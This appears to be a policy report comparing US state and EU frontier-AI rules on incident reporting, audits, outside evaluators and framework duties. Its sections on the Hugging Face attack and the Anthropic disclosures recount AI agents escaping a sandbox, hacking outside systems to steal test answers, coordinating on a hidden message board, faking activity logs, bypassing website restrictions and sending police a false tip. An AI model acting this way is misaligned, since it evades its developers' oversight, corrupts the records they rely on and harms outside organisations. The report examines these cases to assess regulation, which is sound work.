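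| Illinois Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovering this | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
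| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |

The EU reporting periods run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

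When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose an agent belonging to the company with the hospital test escapes the company's control and injures a patient. On 1 June, an engineer notices strange entries in a log. By 4 June, the security team has good evidence that the company's model caused the injury. On 12 June, a committee of senior managers formally concludes that it did.

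In Illinois the report is due on 7 June, 72 hours after the team had its evidence. New York's law gives two starting points joined by "or", so the company might argue that it can count from the committee's decision and report on 15 June. That reading would make the reference to reasonable belief pointless, so 7 June is the safer date. California's period starts when the company "discovers" the incident, a word the law does not define. If a court accepted that the company discovered it on 12 June, the report would be due on 27 June. Under the EU Code, a report of a serious injury would be due on 19 June, counting from when the team had its evidence.

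The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If a company learns that its escaped model is about to attack a hospital, these laws do not require it to call the police unless someone has already been hurt or the model's deception meets all three conditions. The EU Code gives a company ten days to report a death, while New York allows three. But the Code is stricter when a company's model disables a power grid without injuring anyone. The company must tell the AI Office within two days, but may not have to report the incident to the states if the damage stays below $1 billion.

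The state reports can be very short. On California's form, a company reports the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. If it learns more later, it "may" file an amended report, but under the EU Code a company must keep updating the AI Office until it has resolved the incident.

All three states exempt the reports from public records law. The public will see only anonymous, aggregated information in annual reports. These start in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

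### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the first major test of the definition. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack in a sandbox whose only route to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED reported that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

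The models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, from their first foothold on the internet to their entry into Hugging Face's servers, according to the California Assembly background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Mission Local reported that METR's investigators found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board inside OpenAI's systems and that 700 joined the attack.

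Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so OpenAI could have owed a report only if its models had deceived it in the way the definition requires. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the three conditions shortly after the attack and found each of them uncertain:

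| Condition | Argument for reporting | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Deception of the developer | The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions to complete its test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means, without trying to hide it |
| Outside a test designed to bring out this behavior | The test was meant to measure hacking on a set task, not escape or deception | The attack happened during a test of hacking ability |
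| Materially higher catastrophic risk | The models could attack an outside company on their own | The damage was limited, and most improvements in ability raise risk to some degree |

The case for reporting grew stronger in late August, when METR's investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That looks much more like deception of the developer than anything known in July. The finding came after Snow's statement at the hearing, but the state has not announced a different view since. On the second condition, the law excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deception itself. KQED read that exclusion more broadly, as expressly covering the kind of test OpenAI was running.

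The third condition is still the hardest to meet. An attorney general could point out that the laws list evading a developer's control as one way a catastrophe could happen, and that hundreds of agents did this together. OpenAI could answer that stealing test answers is nowhere near as serious as killing 50 people. The law gives no method for judging how close an incident like this is to a catastrophe.

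Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk has grown, until they have the details of the incident. But under the state laws, officials receive a report only if the company has already decided that both are true. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. Because the reports are so short, they argue, a wider definition of a reportable incident would put little burden on companies.

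The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrower scope. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. An agency with few AI specialists could miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones, but an attack on another company's servers by hundreds of escaped agents would be easy to recognize as serious. Ziosi and colleagues treat how to sort incident information as one of California's main choices in carrying out the law, but they also conclude that the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

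### What Wiener and OpenAI said

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law but did not regard the work as finished. By September he was arguing that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He also joined legislators from New York and Illinois in calling the agents' behavior a "warning shot" and asking AI companies for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

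Wiener's claim is plausible. SB 1047 would have given companies 72 hours to report incidents in which a model acted without a user's request, whether or not it deceived anyone. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, and OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack did.

OpenAI said its agents' activity was entirely unauthorized, according to KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026). A spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The change would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, Constantin reported.

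That wording fits the Hugging Face attack closely. It would not cover an escaped model that sabotaged OpenAI's own safety research, because no outside company's information would be at risk. The proposal may also benefit OpenAI commercially. An expert cited in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thought stricter rules could protect the company's lead, since smaller competitors would find them harder to afford.

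Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to draft new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). An executive order cannot change the definition of a critical safety incident, so a company that has a similar escape in California can still decide whether to tell the state.

Companies do not always disclose such events promptly. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not announced. Arnold and Llerena note that voluntary disclosure disadvantages more open companies, because they attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

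### The incidents Anthropic disclosed

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside organizations' systems. A misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

In October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models, some on websites run by federal, state and local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed restrictions on access to public data. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a police department a homicide tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified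 each agency involved.

These incidents would probably not be reportable under any of the state laws. IANS describes no injury or large loss. The false tip deceived the police, but the definition requires deception of the developer. Getting around a website's restrictions does not subvert Anthropic's own controls. If Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained with less than 10^26 operations, it is not a frontier model, and California only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

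The EU Code might require companies to report some of these incidents. Running commands on another organization's website could be a serious cybersecurity breach, depending on what the model accessed, and the Code applies throughout a model's life, including testing. The false tip would be harder to fit into any of the Code's categories.

The federal government responded faster than the states. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported on 9 October, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that the incidents had led the administration to impose a reporting requirement. Such a requirement could eventually replace the state reports. Each of the three laws lets a state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with substantially equivalent or stricter reporting standards, which a developer may then follow instead. New York would still receive a copy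 of each incident report. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required equivalent independent audits.

### Other filings

A company also has to file some documents when nothing has gone wrong.

| Document | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published, not filed | Published; the office could require filing by rule | Published, not filed | Signatories send the AI Office an unredacted copy |
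| Report on each new model | Published, not filed | Published, not filed | Published, not filed | Signatories send the AI Office a full Model Report |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Filed | Filed | Filed | No separate filing |
| Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year | None |

The disclosure statement resembles a business registration. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement gives the company's names and addresses and three contacts for officials' questions. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more, so an investor with a 20 percent stake would no longer be listed after the company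 went public.

The statement contains nothing about the safety of a model unless officials ask for more, but the state learns from it which companies it is supposed to supervise. Both states publish a list of the companies that have filed. They also charge large developers a pro rata share of the cost of running the law, and can fine a company $1,000 for each day its statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. California has neither a register nor a fee, and without a register its Office of Emergency Services has to work out which companies owe it reports.

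New York's office might also try to use its rulemaking power to require reports of escapes that hurt nobody. The New York State Senate's text lists information after an incident and the filing of frameworks as possible additions. A company might object that a rule cannot widen a definition the legislature wrote. The office would have a good answer if it created a separate report for such events and left the definition unchanged.

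In the EU, officials receive some information before a model is finished. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. A company that has signed the EU Code sends the AI Office its framework and, by the time the model goes on the market, a Model Report explaining what risks the company found, how it reduced them and why it decided to go ahead. If the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report, it can take up to 15 more business days to send the full report. It must keep the report up to date so the AI Office can follow the model after release.

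California officials start with much less information. Companies publish their frameworks and transparency reports but do not file them with the state, so the attorney general would have to open an investigation to see any redacted passages. An incident report would be the most obvious reason to investigate, but the law may not require companies to submit one.

### Whistleblowers

When a company wrongly decides that an incident does not qualify, the state may learn of it only from someone else. Anyone can report an incident through the Cal OES portal, but the office has to review only developers' reports. Employees usually know more than outsiders. California and Illinois protect the same kind of safety staff, and both require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the company must send monthly updates to the person who used the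 channel and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, excluding anyone a report accuses. Employees can also go directly to the state agency, the attorney general or a federal authority. California's legislators dropped contractors from the protections late in the process, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). Winshell (2025) argued in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that such changes had left the safeguards weaker than they appear. An engineer outside the safety team who notices an escaped agent may have to rely on general whistleblower law, which Illinois expressly preserves for other employees. Employees in New York depend on the state's general labor law. In the EU, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

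## Does anyone outside the company have to check?

Two kinds of outsider can check a company's safety work. An evaluator tests a model to find out what it can do, and an auditor examines the company's records to find out whether it did what it promised. People often confuse the two. For example, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) describes evaluators as professionals who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that create them.

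Suppose the company with the hospital test has a framework that calls for precautions only if a model breaks into the test network in at least nine out of ten attempts. A new model breaks in six times out of ten, and the company releases it without precautions. An auditor would find that the company ran the test, recorded the result and applied its own rule. An evaluator would find that the model can hack hospitals, but could not tell from the model alone whether anyone at the company had read the results before the release.

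California and New York don't require outside audits or outside testing. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit starting in 2028, and the EU Code requires outside testing, with exceptions.

### Would "we do not use third parties" comply?

The fifth of the ten topics in the state laws is how a developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its mitigations work. In California, a company that wrote "we do not use third parties" would probably comply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September 2025 that SB 53 simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. The law also requires large developers to state in their transparency reports the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they can report that none were.

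The final law probably doesn't require every developer to use third parties. An attorney general could argue that it does, because the wording changed. A July 2025 draft would have required a developer to describe "the extent to which, and how" it would use third parties, and the final law requires it to describe only how it approaches using them. But legislators were narrowing the bill at the time, so they are unlikely to have added a duty by deleting a few words.

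New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles outside checks, so a one-sentence refusal would be riskier there. The company might have to explain why it uses no outsiders and who does the work instead, but it would not have to hire anyone. Illinois uses California's wording here.

The July draft would also have required a company that used outside testers to tell the public how much access they had before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the company had placed on their work or on what they could reveal. Under the final law, a company can report that an outside laboratory tested its model without mentioning that the laboratory had only two days. The omission might break the ban on misleading statements if it gave readers a false impression of the test, but someone would first have to discover it.

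### The audits California dropped

California's legislature has twice considered yearly audits for frontier developers. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026, according to Legiplex.

SB 53 gained an audit requirement in July 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for that month's hearing, compared developers assessing themselves to students grading their own exams. The committee also cited an audit requirement in an early version of New York's RAISE Act. The committee set the first California audits for 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

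The audit requirement lasted about seven weeks. Legislators had removed it by 5 September "to address opposition concerns", according to a later analysis by the committee, which didn't specify the concerns. New York's final law doesn't require audits either.

### How the Illinois audit works

The Illinois General Assembly's bill requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

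The company chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The fee may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The Act does not specify whether other business between the two, such as a consulting contract, counts as a financial interest.

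The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists.

The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not expressly give the auditor access to the model or the right to interview staff.

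The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for ensuring compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out their duties;
- the names of the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, and how the auditor managed them;
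- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

If the company skipped one of 40 promised tests, the auditor might still find that it "substantially" complied with its framework, although the skipped test would belong in the report if it was a material deviation. The attorney general could still seek a penalty for skipping it, because the company's duty to follow its framework isn't limited to substantial compliance.

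The section on frameworks also covers transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and the bans on false statements. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act does not define "internal controls".

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

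DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted report. The Act exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public records law, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could presumably demand one in an investigation. But if a company redacted the worst findings too heavily, officials might not know they had a reason to investigate.

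A company that fails to get an audit faces the Act's usual penalties. An unfavorable audit carries no penalty itself, but it could lead the attorney general to a breach that does. The penalty clause does not cover auditors, even those who sign careless reports. California's July 2025 amendments would have made auditors liable too.

### Compliance with a weak framework

The Illinois auditor does not have to judge whether a framework is good enough. In the hospital example, the company could set its threshold at nine successful break-ins out of ten, release a model that succeeds in six, and receive a clean audit. The auditor's required recommendations cover how to comply, not where to set the threshold. An auditor could volunteer an opinion on that, but a company that disliked it could hire someone else the following year.

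A federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026. The draft, as summarized in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would require federally licensed auditors to assess whether a developer's framework is adequate and would give them access to staff.

| Proposal or law | How often | What the auditor judges | What officials receive |
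|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yearly from 2026 | Compliance with the bill | The unredacted report, if the attorney general asks |
| SB 53, July 2025 amendments (dropped) | Yearly from 2030 | Compliance with the company's protocol, and whether the protocol is clear enough to assess | A summary |
| Illinois Act | Yearly from 2028 | Compliance with the section on frameworks | A redacted report |
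| Great American AI Act (draft) | Twice a year | Compliance, and the adequacy of the framework | The results |

The committee's analysis also describes a similar proposal that Anthropic made in June. Under that proposal, an independent evaluator would publish a review of the company's latest risk report, including any disagreement with the report's overall assessment of risk. An Illinois auditor could confirm that a company had assessed a risk as promised without having to say whether the assessment was right.

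### Outside testing under the EU Code

The outside checks in the EU Code focus on the model. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, and adequate information security.

The Code allows two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that already counts as safe under the Code. It may also do without them if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

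The second exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but a company could exploit it by offering terms that few evaluators would accept. The AI Office could respond by asking for details of how the company searched for evaluators.

Testing continues after release. Unless the exception for similarly safe models applies, the signatory must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This helps them separate what the model can do from what its filters block. The Code requires less on audits, calling for outside assurance of a company's risk management only where appropriate.

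### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In late 2026, two companies voluntarily gave outsiders more access than any of these laws requires. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff members had received access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

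In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organizations to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators can follow decisions as a company makes them, while a yearly auditor has to reconstruct them from records. Access helped METR's investigators find the faked activity logs after the Hugging Face attack.

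Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But those examiners work for a regulator, and a bank cannot remove them. No state law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its evaluators unless the company promises to in its legal framework. Under AB 1, a California bill introduced on 7 December, the state would assign embedded evaluators to large developers, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

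Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised the federal government that they will hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

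The accord brings in auditors a year before Illinois does but, unlike Illinois, has no legal penalty for a missed audit. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies may have to choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

### Are there enough auditors?

The main objection to mandatory audits is that few people are qualified to carry them out. In a letter opposing AB 1405, a California bill on AI auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits.

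The voluntary arrangements lend some support to this. METR is embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and six companies are now looking for auditors. If a handful of organizations check the whole industry, they may share blind spots, and losing one client could hurt any of them badly.

One reply is that demand for auditors will create a supply. Firms have little reason to train auditors whom nobody has to hire, and the Illinois Act gives them almost 18 months from its signing to prepare. A legal requirement can also remove one of the obstacles, since evaluators have had trouble getting access to models and systems. Only the AI companies can grant that access, but a law can require them to.

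States can also set standards for AI auditors. In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying organizations to assess the safety of AI models. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes the certification system as the first in the nation. Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, although the governor has since published recommendations for mandatory independent testing.

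The June version of SB 813 called for a state commission to be set up by 1 July 2027 to write the standards. A commission set up on that date would have had only six months before the first Illinois audits could begin. The Chamber of Commerce objected that the seven members planned at the time could not have the expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI. Setting standards only for frontier developers would be a smaller task.

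Financial independence is harder to ensure, because an auditor paid by the company it checks has a reason to please it. Anthropic's June proposal suggested government funding or a common fund, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Johnson reported that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

The shortage of experts is a weaker objection to the Illinois audit than to outside testing. Checking whether a company ran a promised test mostly takes access to records and ordinary auditing skills, with help from a few specialists. Judging whether the test could have missed a dangerous ability takes much rarer expertise. The audit Illinois requires is therefore easier to staff, but it reveals less about the model.

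Companies can arrange audits before 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit to find problems early. A trial would also give auditors practice before a penalty depends on their work.

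## Which developers must write a framework for the first time?

The state laws require few companies, if any, to write a framework for the first time. They cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have group revenue above $500 million. The American companies that most clearly meet both tests had all published voluntary frameworks before SB 53 took effect. Most of the well-known developers without a framework are based outside the United States. The EU's rules, which have a lower computing threshold and no revenue test, are more likely to cover them.

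### Developers without a framework

Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published a framework for severe risks by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six with no published framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its own devices. The March 2025 version of the list named the same six.

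Other developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, found no published framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. An earlier edition recorded Z.ai's framework as published, but METR never listed one.

The table compares these companies with the twelve on METR's list. "Both lines" means the computing test and the revenue test.

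| Developer | Public framework in December 2025? | Latest known position | Do the state laws require one? | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Separate framework for SB 53 | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Updated in 2026 | Probably | Signed |
| xAI | Yes | Updated | Probably | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Meta | Yes | Updated | Probably | Declined |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No withdrawal known | If a model passes 10^26 | Signed |
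| Naver, NVIDIA | Yes | No withdrawal known | If a model passes 10^26 | Not listed |
| Cohere | Yes | No withdrawal known | Only above both lines | Signed |
| G42, Magic | Yes | No withdrawal known | Only above both lines | Not listed |
| IBM | Summary of practices | No change known | If a model passes 10^26 | Signed |
| Samsung | On-device framework | No change known | If a model passes 10^26 | Not listed |
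| Mistral | No | No full framework | Only above both lines | Signed |
| Alibaba | No | None | If a model passes 10^26 | Not listed |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | No | None | Only above both lines | Not listed |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | No | None known | Only above both lines | Not listed |

The state column contains so many conditions because companies rarely disclose how much computing they used. Outsiders rely on estimates, such as those from the research group Epoch AI. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* plots Epoch AI's estimates against California's threshold. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that analysts estimated only a few models exceeded that threshold.

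The laws may cover fewer companies than the voluntary practice did. Cohere and Magic published frameworks by choice, but neither is known to have crossed either threshold, so both could probably delete their frameworks without breaking any state law.

### Applying the tests

Four invented companies show where the state definitions draw the line.

| Company | Frontier developer? | Framework required? | Other duties |
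|---|---|---|---|
| A retailer with $40 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9.5 × 10^25 operations | No | No | None |
| A start-up with $30 million in revenue and a model at 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No | Basic transparency report, incident reports, no false statements about catastrophic risk |
| A laboratory with $20 million in revenue and a model at 2 × 10^26, owned by a group with $60 billion | Yes | Yes | All duties of a large developer |
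| A software firm with $2 billion in revenue that adds 4 × 10^25 operations to another company's open model, which took 9 × 10^25 | Probably not | Probably not | Probably none |

The retailer is only slightly below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Another 6 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning would bring its total to 1.01 × 10^26 and make it a large frontier developer, with no grace period to write a framework. The duty can also begin before the model exists, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run meant to exceed the threshold.

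The laws' compute threshold applies to each model separately, so the retailer could train ten models at 5 × 10^25 operations each and still have no frontier model. It could also train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, a technique called distillation. The text of SB 53 archived by AGORA does not specify whether the larger model's operations count toward the smaller model's total.

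Whether the start-up must write a framework depends only on its revenue, which doesn't include money from investors. It could raise $5 billion, spend most of it on training and still not have to write one. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so if the start-up's revenue jumped to $600 million in 2027, its duty would begin in January 2028.

The laboratory cannot use this exemption, because SB 53 adds its affiliates' revenue to its own. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the laboratory, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same owner. The law does not define control. A large technology company that holds 15 percent of a start-up and has no power over the start-up's decisions would probably not be an affiliate, even if it supplied all the start-up's computers.

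The software firm's case shows a gap in the drafting. Its finished model took 1.3 × 10^26 operations, and the definition of a frontier model includes the original training run, so the model appears to qualify. But a frontier developer is someone who has trained such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold. The firm used only 4 × 10^25 operations and the original developer used 9 × 10^25, so neither is a frontier developer. On this reading, nobody owes a framework, a transparency report or an incident report for what appears to be a frontier model.

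An attorney general could argue that the computing test expressly counts the original training run, whoever paid for it. That reading would close the gap, but a small firm would also become a frontier developer by lightly adjusting an open model already above the threshold. Legislators who wanted to spare small companies probably did not intend that. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original computing. The software firm used 44 percent, so it would count as a provider.

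Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that New York exempts accredited colleges engaged in academic research, while California's SB 53 has no such exemption. A private university with more than $500 million in revenue could therefore have to write a framework under SB 53 if it trained a frontier model.

### Signing, refusing and staying silent in Europe

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). The presumption covers GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The retailer with a model at 9.5 × 10^25 operations would have no obligations in California but would have to assess and reduce systemic risks if it offered the model in the EU.

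The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, so signing the Code does not by itself mean that a company must give the AI Office a framework.

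xAI signed only the safety chapter. It accepted the commitment to write a framework and must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign at all, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported. He added that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

A provider that refuses to sign the Code still has the underlying duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a provider must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they meet its obligations, for example by comparing them one by one with the Code's measures.

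It may also receive more requests for information and model access, because the office knows less about how it works. Meta already has a framework it can use as evidence. A company without one would have to produce much the same material for the comparison, so it would be hard in practice to comply without writing something like a framework.

Mistral is the clearest candidate for a first framework under EU rules. It promised one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, but The Midas Project (2025) listed it among the companies that had not fully kept that promise by February 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still advising Mistral to publish a full framework, and placed it last of the nine companies it ranked.

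Mistral may nevertheless have written a framework. If any of its models poses systemic risk, it must give one to the AI Office, but the public may never see it. The office could therefore have a complete framework that no public index lists.

### Chinese developers

Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu each have revenue far above $500 million, so SB 53 would require them to write a framework as soon as they started training a model meant to use more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek and Z.ai would have to write one only if their revenue also exceeded $500 million. Nothing in SB 53 limits it to companies based in California, and Morrison Foerster concludes that it may apply to developers elsewhere. New York's law applies only if a company develops, deploys or operates its model at least partly in the state.

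Many Chinese developers release their weights for anyone to download. That counts as deployment under the state laws, so a company can deploy a model in New York without an office or a paying customer there.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organized by a state-backed industry alliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The companies agreed to assess models before release, test them throughout their life cycle and fix the risks they found. A July 2025 version also covered misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

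These commitments lack the if-then structure of a voluntary framework. The closest Chinese equivalent is an example framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, wrote for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop development or release.

Chinese developers publish little about their test results. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI in which three of thirteen had published risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without releasing the findings. Chinese law requires providers of many public chatbots to register their models and pass a security assessment before launch, but the rules mostly concern content, discrimination and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China also require frameworks for catastrophic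 risk.

A state that wanted to enforce its law against a Chinese developer would face three obstacles. First, it would have to prove that training a model had taken more than 10^26 operations, but the records are in China and outside figures are estimates. Second, a court would have to find that the company had enough connection with the state. Selling subscriptions to Californians would probably suffice, but posting weights on a website available worldwide might not. Third, the state would have to collect the penalty. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's civil penalties, so the state would need to find the company's money or property in the United States.

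From January 2027, New York will keep a public list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement. A company with no American assets could ignore the daily fine for not filing, but banks, universities and other cautious customers could check the list before using its model.

The EU can make a stronger threat. Non-European suppliers fall under the AI Act when they serve the European market, as 高 (2026) explained to Chinese business readers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission can restrict a model's access to that market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The company would then lose its paying European customers even if it never paid a fine. A restriction would come too late for weights that people have already downloaded.

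### How good are first frameworks?

The Future of Life Institute's index listed four developers without a full framework, and none of them had published one by June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. The best evidence on what newcomers write therefore comes from companies that voluntarily adopted frameworks after the three pioneers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each pioneer's framework had all nine of the common parts METR identified, while those of the nine later adopters had about seven on average.

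| Later adopter | Parts present (of 9) | Parts missing |
|---|---|---|
| G42, Meta, Microsoft | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Conditions for halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Conditions for halting deployment; full elicitation |
| xAI | 6 | Conditions for halting development; full elicitation; timing of evaluations |
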